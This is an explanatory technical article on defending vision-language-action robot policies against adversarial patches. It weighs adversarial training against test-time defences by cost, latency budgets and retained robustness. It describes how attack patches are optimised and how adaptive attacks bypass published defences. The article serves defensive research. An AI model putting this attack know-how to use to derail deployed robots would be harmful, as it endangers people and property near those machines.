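# Training-only adversarial defences for real-time control, and how much robustness they retain

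## What is a training-only defence?

A training-only defence makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, before deployment. The model's architecture and the amount of computation per decision stay the same. Researchers first developed these defences for image classifiers and later applied them to robots, where a model may have to make several decisions a second and has little time for extra checks.

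*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports an experiment that shows the kind of attack these defences must withstand. OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled a ROKAE robot arm under an overhead camera. The experimenters printed a pattern 18 cm square and mounted it on a rigid support in the workspace, roughly facing the camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The pattern affected the model only through the camera images.

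### Attacks on a robot's camera

The printed pattern is an adversarial patch. It belongs to the wider family of adversarial attacks, inputs that someone alters on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. The best-known attacks change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see. That is often impractical against a physical system, as Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, because the attacker may have no way to edit the pixels directly. A patch is visible, but it needs no such access. If $v$ is the camera image, $\delta$ the patch and $p$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, the model receives

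$$v \oplus \delta = (1-p)\odot v + p\odot\delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker finds $\delta$ by optimisation: start from a random pattern, measure how far it throws the model off, follow the gradient to a more harmful pattern, and repeat. Against a robot, the same piece of paper has to work in frame after frame while the arm moves. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) therefore treats the attack as a search for one "universal" patch that does damage across time steps, viewpoints and scenes.

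A robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes what the sensors report next, so one mistake can affect later decisions in a way that mislabelling a single photograph does not. A gripper that closes two centimetres too far to the left may knock a cup over, and the next image then shows a situation that was rare in the training data. Errors can build up in this way, although the robot can also use new sensor readings to correct itself. Robotics researchers therefore usually judge a policy (the rule or model that picks the actions) by whole attempts at a task.

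Most of the robot policies in this literature are vision-language-action (VLA) models. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain that developers build them by fine-tuning a model already trained on web images and text to output robot actions. A visual encoder turns the image into features, lists of numbers that describe small tiles of the picture, and a language-model backbone combines these with the instruction to produce an action. Two VLA models recur in this literature. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open model with 7 billion parameters, which learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations and outputs a 7-dimensional action. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) presented a model of the same name with 3.3 billion parameters, which produces an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future actions, in one run. A patch does its first damage in the visual encoder,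 which in OpenVLA has only about 600 million parameters and so takes comparatively little compute to retrain.

### Adversarial training

The standard training-only defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks that the training program generates against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

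$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta,x,y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ is the right answer. For a robot policy, $x$ could be a camera image with its instruction, and $y$ the action that a human demonstrator took. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum, $W$, is the loss under the most harmful of these changes. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum means that training adjusts the weights to keep the average low. A universal patch uses one $\delta$ for all images, so the maximum moves outside the average.

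The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ determines which attacks the defence is trained against. Mądry and colleagues let it contain tiny changes to every pixel. For a patch attack, it would contain any change inside a small area and none outside. If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack from that set can fool the model, but a larger patch or a different kind of manipulation could still do so.

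Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so training approximates it. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point near $x$, moves the input a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it has left, and repeats. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it reached similar losses. They conjectured from this that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers and pixel-wise changes, so it is unclear how far it applies to patches in front of a robot.

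The inner search makes the method computationally intensive, because each step needs a forward pass, in which the network computes its output, and a backward pass, which yields the gradient. Ordinary training needs one such pair per weight update. With $K$ attack steps it needs about $K+1$, so a ten-step attack makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation. Old attacks are of limited use, because the pattern that most degraded the model's performance before an update may degrade it less afterwards. Xu and colleagues use the same nested loop to defend a VLA's visual encoder, and reset the patch to random noise at intervals so that the encoder learns to withstand more than one patch.

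None of this work remains at run time. The finished network has the same layers and number of weights as before, and only the weights' values differ, so a forward pass takes the same number of multiplications and additions. However, Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images. If a developer responds by choosing a bigger network, every decision needs more computation.

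### When a defence does its computing

Surveys classify defences differently. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) groups them by processing stage and by whether the model's parameters change, into training-time defences, test-time adaptation and "training-free" methods that work on the input or its features. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates robust training from robust inference. For a controller, it makes more sense to classify defences by when their computation happens, since only computation during operation can delay an action.

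| Defence | What it does | When it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacks generated against it | Before deployment |
| Distillation | Trains a model to imitate the outputs or features of another | Before deployment |
| Purification | Processes the input to remove the attack before the model sees it | On every input |
| Ensemble | Runs several models and combines or compares their outputs | On every input |
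| Per-input optimisation | Adjusts a prompt or the image itself afresh for each input | On every input |
| Detector | Looks for signs of an attack and triggers a response | Check on every input, response only after an alarm |

Distillation can be the whole defence, as in the "defensive distillation" that Mądry and colleagues list among earlier proposals, or it can support another training method. In TIMA, which Fu and Zhang describe, distillation keeps the model's features consistent while adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights.

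A detector has to examine every input, and its response, such as purifying the image or stopping the arm, comes while the robot is under attack. A designer has to leave time for both, even though attacks are presumably rare. *Fast Preemption* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists other weaknesses. Detectors often learn from known attacks and may miss new ones, and a false alarm on a harmless image lowers ordinary performance. With an ensemble, an attacker who knows about all the members can optimise one attack against all of them.

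The sources seem to disagree about how much delay purification adds. Fu and Zhang say training-free methods work in real time with minimal overhead, while *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that purification often slows inference. Both can be right, because purification methods range from adding random noise to having a generative model redraw the input, and Fu and Zhang's comparisons concern the classification of single images rather than real-time control.

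Some cases are borderline. Suppose a developer inserts a small filter between the visual encoder and the backbone, trains it once and then freezes it. All the learning happens before deployment, but every forward pass runs through the filter, so it is a test-time defence by the definition used here, even if the delay is tiny. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune large models efficiently, can count as training-only. It learns a small correction to an existing weight matrix, which the developer can add into the matrix after training, leaving no extra module.

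Adversarial prompt tuning leaves the model's weights alone and learns a more robust text prompt in advance. Strictly speaking, that puts it outside the definition, although a learned prompt of ordinary length adds almost nothing at run time. The "preemptive" defences that Wang and colleagues favour alter an image before an attacker gets hold of it. They suit photographs that someone is about to publish, but they are of little use against a printed patch, which is already in the scene when the camera records it.

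### Measuring what a defence preserves

Clean performance is how well a model does when no attack is present. For robots it is usually measured by the success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the robot completes the task. The failure rate is the percentage in which it doesn't. Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced to study how robots learn one task after another. Work on VLA models mostly uses four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot must identify one of two identical bowls by its location and put it on a plate. Object varies the object to pick up, while Goal keeps the objects and their layout the same but varies what the robot should do with them. Long consists of ten longer tasks. An attempt succeeds only if the simulator finds that every goal condition is met, such as the bowl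 being on the plate, so an almost finished task counts as a failure.

The number of attempts limits how small a difference between two defences such a test can detect. *CondenseVLA* (2026), a paper on a robot policy with a memory for past images, runs 50 attempts per task, or 500 per suite, and repeats this with three random seeds. If the true success rate is 80%, a score from 500 independent attempts has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. A two-point gap between two defended models on one suite therefore means little without more runs.

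LIBERO also has a more serious weakness, which is that models may score well by memorising its tasks. Kadam and Parsa report that recent models score 97% to 98.6% on it, but that OpenVLA and π0, which both scored above 90% on the standard tasks, fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the source of that test, argues that scores above 90% largely reflect memorisation. A defence that preserves LIBERO performance may therefore preserve a largely memorised routine.

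Results also depend on which model the attacker targeted. In a fixed attack, the attacker optimises against the undefended model and then uses the result, unchanged, on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises again, this time against the defended model. Adversarial training is meant to prepare a model for adaptive attacks, because the inner maximum in the formula above always refers to the current weights. The adaptive attack is also the harder test, since the attacker can still reuse the old patch if optimising again finds nothing better. Apart from sampling noise, the defended model's success rate under a fixed attack is therefore at least as high as under the best adaptive attack.

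The literature has no agreed measure of how much robustness a defence retains. Xu and colleagues report failure rates. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) gives success rates under fixed and adaptive attacks and the drop between them in percentage points, and *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* also uses an attack success rate, which keeps score from the attacker's side. Two ratios put such figures on a common footing. Let $C$ be the undefended model's success without an attack, $A$ its success under attack, and $D$ the defended model's success under attack. Then

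$$\text{robustness retention}=\frac{D}{C},\qquad \text{recovery share}=\frac{D-A}{C-A}.$$

Suppose a hypothetical robot succeeds in 80% of attempts without an attack, 20% under attack, and 65% under attack once it has a defence. Its retention is 65/80, or 81%. The attack lowered its success rate by 60 percentage points and the defence restored 45 of them, so its recovery share is 45/60, or 75%.

Retention makes a defence look better than it is when the attack is weak. If the patch had only reduced success to 70%, a defence that did nothing would still score 88% on retention, though its recovery share would be zero. But the recovery share is unreliable when $C$ and $A$ are close, because a few lucky attempts can then change it a lot.

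Neither ratio includes the defended model's own clean performance. Suppose the defence in the example had lowered success without an attack from 80% to 66%. Retention would still be 81% and the recovery share 75%, although the robot would fail 14 more times in every 100 ordinary attempts. Dividing by the defended model's own clean score would be even more misleading, since 65/66 is 98%. If all failures are equally bad, this defence is worthwhile only when attacks occur in more than about 24% of attempts. Above that rate, the 45 points it gains under attack outweigh the 14 it loses otherwise. Failures under attack may be more dangerous than ordinary ones, such as dropping a cup, which would lower the break-even rate. Calculating this rate requires the defended model's clean success rate as a separate figure.

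## How much time does a control loop leave for a defence?

Researchers who harden robot policies through training often reject test-time defences as too slow. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) calls them unviable for high-frequency control on robots' limited onboard hardware, and *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects to the computation earlier defences need to run large external models. Whether a defence is too slow depends on the robot's latency budget, which is the longest its controller can take from observation to action and still work as intended. An arm folding shirts can tolerate a much longer delay than one catching an object.

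### From camera to motor

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, timed most of the steps in one control cycle. In their experiment one gripper drops a marker pen, and a second gripper below has to close at the right moment. The VLA model π0 watches through a camera that takes 30 images a second and decides when to close. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The camera exposes an image, processes it and sends it to the computer. This takes about two frames, or 67 ms.
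2. The computer shrinks the image to the size the model expects, in under 0.1 ms if the code is good.
3. The model runs on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card (GPU). For two images, the visual encoder takes about 4 ms, the language backbone 12.5 ms and the action expert, which generates the action chunk, 11 ms.
4. The gripper receives the command and closes within 60 ms.

These steps add up to about 155 ms. If the pen starts to fall just after an exposure, up to 33 ms pass before the next one, so the slowest reaction takes nearly 190 ms. The gripper caught the pen in all ten attempts. The pen falls about 30 cm, which takes roughly 250 ms, so by this estimate a defence could have added at most 60 ms. Ma and colleagues also measured a delay of over 100 ms in the RealSense cameras common in robotics research. Using one of those would have taken up more than half of the 60 ms.

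A purifier has to finish before step 3 can begin, so it adds its full run time to the cycle. An ensemble lengthens step 3 unless each member has its own GPU, and per-input optimisation repeats parts of that step many times. A detector can run alongside the policy, but it can stop a bad action before it starts only if the controller holds every action until the detector finishes. Adversarial training does not change any of the four steps.

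Published run times often cover only part of such a cycle. *TurboVLA* (2026), a paper on a small, fast policy, measures only from when the image is already on the GPU to when the action chunk is ready. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) also included the network and image resizing. They ran π0.5, a successor of π0, on a workstation connected by cable to the robot's own computer. With a fixed robot, a request for new actions took 109 ms on average, of which the model took 97 ms. With a mobile robot, it took 139 ms because the network and the small computer that resized the images were slower. A defence could therefore fit within the control cycle on one robot but be too slow on another with the same GPU.

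### Average, worst case and jitter

A deadline applies to every cycle, so even the slowest run must meet it. The average run time determines how many images a policy can process in a minute, but a policy that averages 60 ms still misses a 100 ms deadline whenever a run takes 150 ms. *FreshVLA* (2026) is more informative than most papers here because it reports both a median (85.2 ms) and a 95th percentile (87.6 ms) for its baseline policy. These figures still don't show how long the slowest 5% of runs take, and at 11 or 12 runs a second, one of those occurs roughly every two seconds.

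Jitter is the variation in delay from one cycle to the next. In *The Jitter Margin and Its Application in the Design of Real-Time Control*, Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues (2004) split delay into a constant part, which is the shortest time a cycle can take, and a varying part added to it. In one of their examples, a controller reads its sensor every 10 ms. The loop remains stable with a constant delay of up to 7.8 ms. If the delay can vary freely from zero upwards, they can guarantee stability only up to 3.7 ms. *Jitter Considerations for Worst-Case Performance* explains that constant delay is easier to handle because the system still behaves the same way at all times, so the usual design methods remain valid.

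Jitter counts against a detector that starts a purifier only after an alarm. Its average run time is low because alarms are rare, but the occasional slow cycle adds jitter, and an attacker can cause one at will. A purifier that takes equally long on every image is easier to plan for. A designer can also remove jitter by holding every action until a fixed time has passed. Ordinary cycles then take as long as the slowest one, but in the example from Cervin and colleagues the limit rises from 3.7 to 7.8 ms.

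### Why delay harms control

The first problem is that the scene has changed by the time the policy acts. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) describes simulated tests in which the target keeps moving at 6 cm a second while the policy computes. At that speed, a policy with a delay of 109 ms aims about 7 mm behind the target, unless it has learned to aim ahead. A defence that adds 200 ms increases the error to almost 2 cm, and one that adds five seconds increases it to about 30 cm.

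Delay also weakens feedback itself. A controller corrects an error by pushing against it, and a correction that comes too late pushes in the wrong direction. To work out how much delay a loop can tolerate, control engineers imagine cutting it open, feeding in a steady oscillation and comparing it with what comes back after one trip through the controller and the robot. Slow oscillations usually come back larger and fast ones smaller. At the crossover frequency, the oscillation comes back at its original size. The returning oscillation also lags the original, and because the controller subtracts what it measures, a lag of half a cycle, or 180 degrees, makes the correction add to the error. The phase margin is how far the lag at the crossover frequency falls short of 180 degrees.

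A constant delay of $\tau$ seconds leaves the size of an oscillation unchanged but adds a lag of $\omega\tau$ radians, where $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per second. The course notes *Delay and delay margin* derive from this the largest extra delay that a loop can take before it becomes unstable:

$$\tau_{\max}=\frac{\varphi_m}{\omega_c}$$

Here $\varphi_m$ is the phase margin in radians and $\omega_c$ is the crossover frequency in radians per second. For a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a crossover frequency of 2 Hz, the margin is $\pi/4$, or 0.785 radians, and the frequency is $2\pi\times 2$, or 12.6 radians per second. Dividing the margin by the frequency gives 0.062 seconds, so the loop can tolerate about 62 ms of extra delay. As a check, one cycle at 2 Hz lasts 500 ms, and 45 degrees is an eighth of a cycle, or 62.5 ms.

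The usable delay is shorter, because a delay of 62 ms puts the loop on the verge of instability. Cervin and colleagues cite the usual advice to keep a phase margin of at least 30 to 45 degrees. A designer who wants to keep 30 of the 45 degrees can lose only 15, which corresponds to a delay of 21 ms. Faster loops leave even less time. In another of their examples, the crossover frequency is about 9 Hz and the phase margin is 35 degrees, so a delay of 10.5 ms is enough to bring the loop to instability.

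The formula assumes a linear system and a constant delay, and a VLA model is far from linear. Robots also usually have several nested loops. As Ma and colleagues describe it, a VLA model makes mid-level decisions, and other algorithms control forces and torques at higher frequencies. A slow purifier delays only the loop that runs through the camera, so it won't make the joints shake. For an arm that follows a moving object by sight, the 62 ms is a rough guide to how much delay that outer loop can tolerate.

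### How fast current policies run

A policy's speed can mean how many inputs it processes per second or how many actions it produces per second. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a paper on a robotic endoscope, reports both. Its model takes 70 ms per input, or about 14 fresh inputs a second. Because each run produces a chunk of actions, the model could in theory supply an action every 3.5 ms, or about 285 a second. In the same test, OpenVLA produced one action per input, at 5.2 a second. A purifier or detector has to run once for each fresh input, so its speed should be compared with the input rate.

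*IMLE-VLA* (2026) shows how quickly run times are falling. Its model generates the action chunk in a single step and runs 3.67 times as fast as its baseline, which refines the chunk repeatedly. The table gives the time per run for several policies. The measurements vary in what they include and in the number of cameras, so small differences mean little.

| Policy | GPU | Time per run | Runs per second | Source |
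|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | RTX 5090 | 191 ms | 5.2 | *EndoVLA-OOV* |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant that outputs chunks | A100 | 321 ms | 3.1 | Earlier result cited by Black and colleagues |
| π0, plain PyTorch code, two cameras | RTX 4090 | 107 ms | 9 | Ma and colleagues |
| π0, developers' own code, two cameras | RTX 4090 | 54 ms | 19 | Ma and colleagues |
| π0, optimised code, two cameras | RTX 4090 | 27 ms | 37 | Ma and colleagues |
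| π0.5 | RTX 4090 | 76 ms | 13 | Black and colleagues |
| FreshVLA's baseline policy | H200 | 85 ms | 12 | *FreshVLA* |
| TurboVLA | RTX 4090 | 31 ms | 32 | *TurboVLA* |
| IMLE-VLA | L40S | 18 ms | 55 | *IMLE-VLA* |

The three rows for π0 are for the same model on the same card, so the 80 ms saving came from better code alone. A developer could use that time for a defence. If a robot seems to have no time for one, the reason may therefore be its software more than its task.

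Hardware matters even more. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated that π0 could run in 53 ms on a Jetson Thor, which is small enough to mount on a robot, and in 3 ms on a B100, a data-centre card. These are theoretical best cases, and real code on an RTX 4090 reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. A mobile robot can use the faster card through a nearby server, with a calculated total of 8.4 ms over Wi-Fi 7. Over 4G the total was 73 ms, longer than on the Thor.

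Most of these policies are too slow to compute each action just before the robot needs it. *DiscreteRTC* (2026) puts a typical controller's period at 20 to 50 ms, and *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes finishing within one period as practically unattainable for a policy. The fastest policies in the table can now do it, at least when counting only the model's run time. The others depend on action chunks.

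### Adding 5 ms, 200 ms or 5 seconds

The π0.5 robot with a fixed base has the most complete published timings, so it makes a good test case. Its controller needs an action every 20 ms, and each run of the model produces 50 actions, enough for one second of motion.

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out 25 actions, then stops and waits for the next chunk. Each wait lasts about 87 ms, of which the model takes 76 ms and the network and other steps take 11 ms. In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving. Black and colleagues add real-time chunking, a method that makes consecutive chunks join smoothly. Its extra computation brings the total delay to 109 ms.

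Asynchronous execution works only if the new chunk arrives before the robot runs out of usable actions. Let $H$ be the number of actions in a chunk, $d$ the delay in controller steps and $s$ the number of actions the robot carries out between the start of one run and the start of the next. Real-time chunking requires

$$d \le s \le H-d .$$

$d$ can therefore be at most half of $H$, or 25 steps (500 ms) here. The loop already uses 109 ms, so about 390 ms remain for a defence, less an allowance for jitter.

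The next table shows the effect of each purifier length, with $s=25$ and the delay rounded up to whole steps. The image an action is based on is oldest at the end of a chunk, $s+d$ steps after the model received it.

| Added time | Synchronous: wait after each half-second of motion | Asynchronous: delay | Asynchronous: oldest image in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 ms | 6 steps | 0.62 s |
| 5 ms | 92 ms | 6 steps | 0.62 s |
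| 200 ms | 287 ms | 16 steps | 0.82 s |
| 5 s | 5.1 s | 256 steps, so the robot runs out of actions | Not possible |

The 5 ms defence makes almost no difference. A 200 ms defence makes a synchronous robot take about a third longer to complete the same motion, while an asynchronous robot keeps moving but acts on older images. A five-second defence makes asynchronous execution impossible, and a synchronous robot would move only 9% of the time.

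### Hiding the delay

The best evidence that a robot can tolerate some extra computation comes from Black and colleagues, who tested longer delays on real robots. They added 100 or 200 ms to each run of π0.5 in six two-armed tasks, such as folding laundry, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. With real-time chunking, the robots completed their tasks as fast as they did without the added delay. With synchronous execution, they slowed steadily as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks, an older way to smooth the motion, made the arms oscillate so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

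By the formula above, a 200 ms delay would destabilise a camera loop with a crossover of 2 Hz and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The tasks in this experiment probably didn't need such a fast loop, because cloth and cables mostly stay where they are, and the robot could retry until time ran out in every task except the candle one. The same researchers also simulated 12 tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing. In those simulations, real-time chunking at a fixed delay always did better when the robot replanned more often, and a slow defence would prevent frequent replanning.

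Asynchronous execution hides delay but doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a robot connected to a distant data centre over 4G could receive about 50 action chunks a second, but each would be based on an image more than a quarter of a second old. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) reports that if the people who recorded the training demonstrations acted partly on what they had seen earlier, asynchronous methods can also produce a narrower range of actions than the original policy and react less well.

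Under attack, the main drawback of the delay a defence adds is that each image determines a longer stretch of motion. Suppose the π0.5 robot replans as often as it can, so that $s=d$. Each image then determines 6 actions (0.12 seconds of motion) without a defence, and 16 actions (0.32 seconds) with a defence that adds 200 ms. A hand moving at 20 cm a second travels 2.4 cm in the first case and 6.4 cm in the second. If the defence fails to clean an image, the robot therefore goes further off course before it can use the next one.

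Real-time chunking may also carry an error into the next chunk. It fixes the first $d$ actions of a new chunk to those of the old one, because the robot will carry them out before the new chunk is ready. It then pulls later actions towards the old plan, less strongly the further ahead they are. A plan based on an attacked image could therefore influence the next plan even if the next image is clean. Black and colleagues did not test this, since their experiments involved no attacks. Replanning more often is only a partial remedy, because a patch that stays in view will be in the next image too. It helps most when the patch is visible only briefly or works only from certain angles.

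### When real time rules out a defence

If a robot arm handles stationary objects and can safely pause, a 200 ms defence makes it work somewhat more slowly or act on slightly older images. The objection that test-time defences are too slow is weak for such an arm, and the developer can weigh the lost time against the protection. Even a five-second delay might be acceptable for a single check before a task begins.

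The objection holds when the robot cannot pause and the worst-case delay, including the defence, exceeds half the length of an action chunk. A robot that is balancing or catching cannot pause because it has no safe position to hold while it waits. The objection also holds when the task requires a quick reaction, however long the chunks are. The falling pen left at most 60 ms, and a camera loop that tracks moving objects at 2 Hz has about 20 ms available if it is to keep a sensible phase margin.

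A hard deadline also rules out any defence whose run time has no upper limit, such as an optimisation that repeats until the image looks clean or a request to a model over an unreliable network. The developer can cut the defence off after a fixed time, but the policy then has to act on an image that may not be fully cleaned. On a robot that carries its own computer, the defence and the policy may have to share one chip. A Jetson Thor takes at least 53 ms to run π0 alone, already longer than the typical controller period, and running a defence on the same chip can slow the policy further.

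## What do test-time defences of image classifiers cost, and how much do they protect?

Researchers have studied test-time defences most closely on image classifiers, which only have to name the object in a photograph and face no deadline. Most tests use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker may usually change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Robust accuracy, the percentage of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack, corresponds to a robot's success rate under attack.

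### Purification with a diffusion model

The usual reference point for purification is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images by removing noise bit by bit. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the image, enough to drown out the attacker's much smaller changes.
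2. Run the denoiser repeatedly, lowering the noise a little each time, until a clean-looking image remains.
3. Classify that image.

The second step takes nearly all the time. Let $x$ be the current image, $\sigma$ its noise level and $D(x,\sigma)$ the denoiser's guess at the clean image. To reach a lower noise level $\sigma'$, the simplest version computes

$$x' = x + \left(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right)\big(D(x,\sigma)-x\big).$$

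Going from a noise level of 1.0 to 0.9 therefore moves the image a tenth of the way towards the guess. The guess is poor while the image is very noisy, so the method takes many small steps and computes a new guess after each one. If one run of the denoiser takes time $t_D$ and one run of the classifier takes $t_C$, purifying an image in $N$ steps and then classifying it takes about $N t_D + t_C$. The steps cannot run in parallel, because each starts from the result of the one before.

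DiffPure needs enough noise to remove the attack, but not so much that it erases the picture. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, its diffusion model lost a bamboo stick from a photograph of a panda at a moderate noise level, and lost the panda at a higher one. With a fixed step size, more noise also requires more steps. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) reports that DiffPure took 5.52, 11.06 and 17.07 seconds per ImageNet image at noise settings of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the setting. If these settings correspond to 50, 100 and 150 steps of a 1,000-step schedule, each step takes about 0.11 seconds.

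The next table compares published run times for ImageNet images. A dash marks a detail missing from the published table. Nguyen and colleagues used images of 256 by 256 pixels and a single H100, a data-centre GPU. Lee and Kim's 2023 method can purify the same image several times in a row. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) introduced the distilled purifier of the same name.

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Time per image | GPU | Measured by |
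|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 s | H100 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DiffPure, three noise settings | – | 5.52, 11.06 and 17.07 s | – | Guesmi and Shafique |
| DiffPure | – | about 53 s | – | Huang and colleagues |
| Lee and Kim's method, one run | 200 | 15.88 s | H100 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Lee and Kim's method, eight runs | 620 | 46.98 s | H100 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 s | H100 | Nguyen and colleagues |
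| DBLP | – | about 0.2 s | – | Huang and colleagues |

All the speed figures for DiffPure come from researchers who were promoting a faster rival, and they differ by a factor of 13. The GPU, the noise setting and the quality of the code could each explain part of this. Claimed speed-ups also depend on the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues advertise a 47-fold speed-up for NADD over the best earlier method (43-fold by their own table), but NADD is only about four times as fast as DiffPure on the same GPU.

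### Purifying in fewer steps

NADD is faster than DiffPure almost entirely because it takes fewer steps; each step takes about 37 ms, compared with 41 ms for DiffPure. NADD also adds much more noise, so it keeps the image recognisable by pulling it back towards a point close to the original but not identical to it. This pull has to stop before the process ends. When Nguyen and colleagues let it continue, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the attacker's changes along with the image.

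DBLP goes further by using distillation to train a "consistency model", which learns to jump from a noisy image straight to the clean one. During training, the model must give the same answer from two neighbouring points on a denoising path, so that it can eventually skip most of the path. It works on a compressed version of the image, which reduces the computation per step. Huang and colleagues found that extra steps raised robust accuracy slightly but took much longer. DBLP takes 0.2 seconds, which would fit into the roughly 390 ms that the π0.5 arm had left for a defence if the robot's GPU were as fast as theirs. NADD would still be too slow because it takes over a second.

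### Optimising the network for each input

Some test-time defences correct the network's internal activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, instead of changing the image. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) borrowed this idea from control engineering in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*. The loop in the title is inside the network and is unrelated to a robot's movements.

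Before deployment, they record each layer's activations on clean images and find a simpler description of them, for example by principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most. Let $\mathcal{E}_t(x_t)$ be the activation $x_t$ of layer $t$ after compression to this description and reconstruction. A clean image loses little in the process, so a large difference between $\mathcal{E}_t(x_t)$ and $x_t$ suggests an attack. During operation, the defence looks for corrections $u_t$, one for each layer, that minimise

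$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\lVert \mathcal{E}_t(x_t)-x_t\rVert^2+u_t^{\top}R\,u_t\Big).$$

The first term pulls the activations back towards normal ones, and the second, weighted by the matrix $R$, keeps the corrections small. The defence starts with every correction $u_t$ at zero, then repeatedly runs the network forwards, computes gradients backwards and updates every $u_t$. It has to do this for each new image, which adds inference time, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

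They reported that the method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 50% against projected gradient descent with changes of up to 2/255. At 8/255 it reached only 11%. Their own theory points to a possible weakness. Split an attack into a part $z^{\parallel}$ that resembles the normal variation between images and a part $z^{\perp}$ that does not. For a simplified linear network with orthogonal weights, the squared error left after $t$ layers is

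$$\alpha^{2t}\lVert z^{\perp}\rVert^2+\lVert z^{\parallel}\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is below 1 and gets smaller as the penalty on corrections does. The corrections shrink the unusual part at every layer but leave the other part untouched. An attacker who knows about the defence could therefore look for changes that resemble normal variation.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked the method again. No trained model was publicly available, so they trained their own with the published code. Against a fixed attack, their copy had a robust accuracy of 34.5%, compared with 50% for the original and 0% for the undefended network. Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the gradient through the whole inner optimisation was too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues approximated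 this gradient by letting the defence find its corrections, treating them as constants and computing the gradient through the final forward pass only. With this approximation, the same 20-step attack cut robust accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger optimiser cut it to 5.6%. In their tests, the defence made each prediction take 59 times as long.

### Nine defences under stronger attacks

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated eight other defences that optimise or iterate during operation. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 (2/255 for Chen and colleagues' method). The last column shows how the same classifier did without the test-time defence.

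| What the defence does with each input | Run time | Earlier result | Re-evaluation | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through a layer designed to be stable | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Changes the image until a detector rates it as clean | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Pushes the image away from all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
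| Changes the image until altered copies have matching features | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Takes one step towards what a discriminator network rates as clean | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Corrects the activations of every layer (Chen and colleagues) | 59× | 34.5% (reproduced) | 5.6% | 0% |
| Denoises ten noisy copies and averages the predictions | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Changes the image until two altered copies get the same prediction | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |

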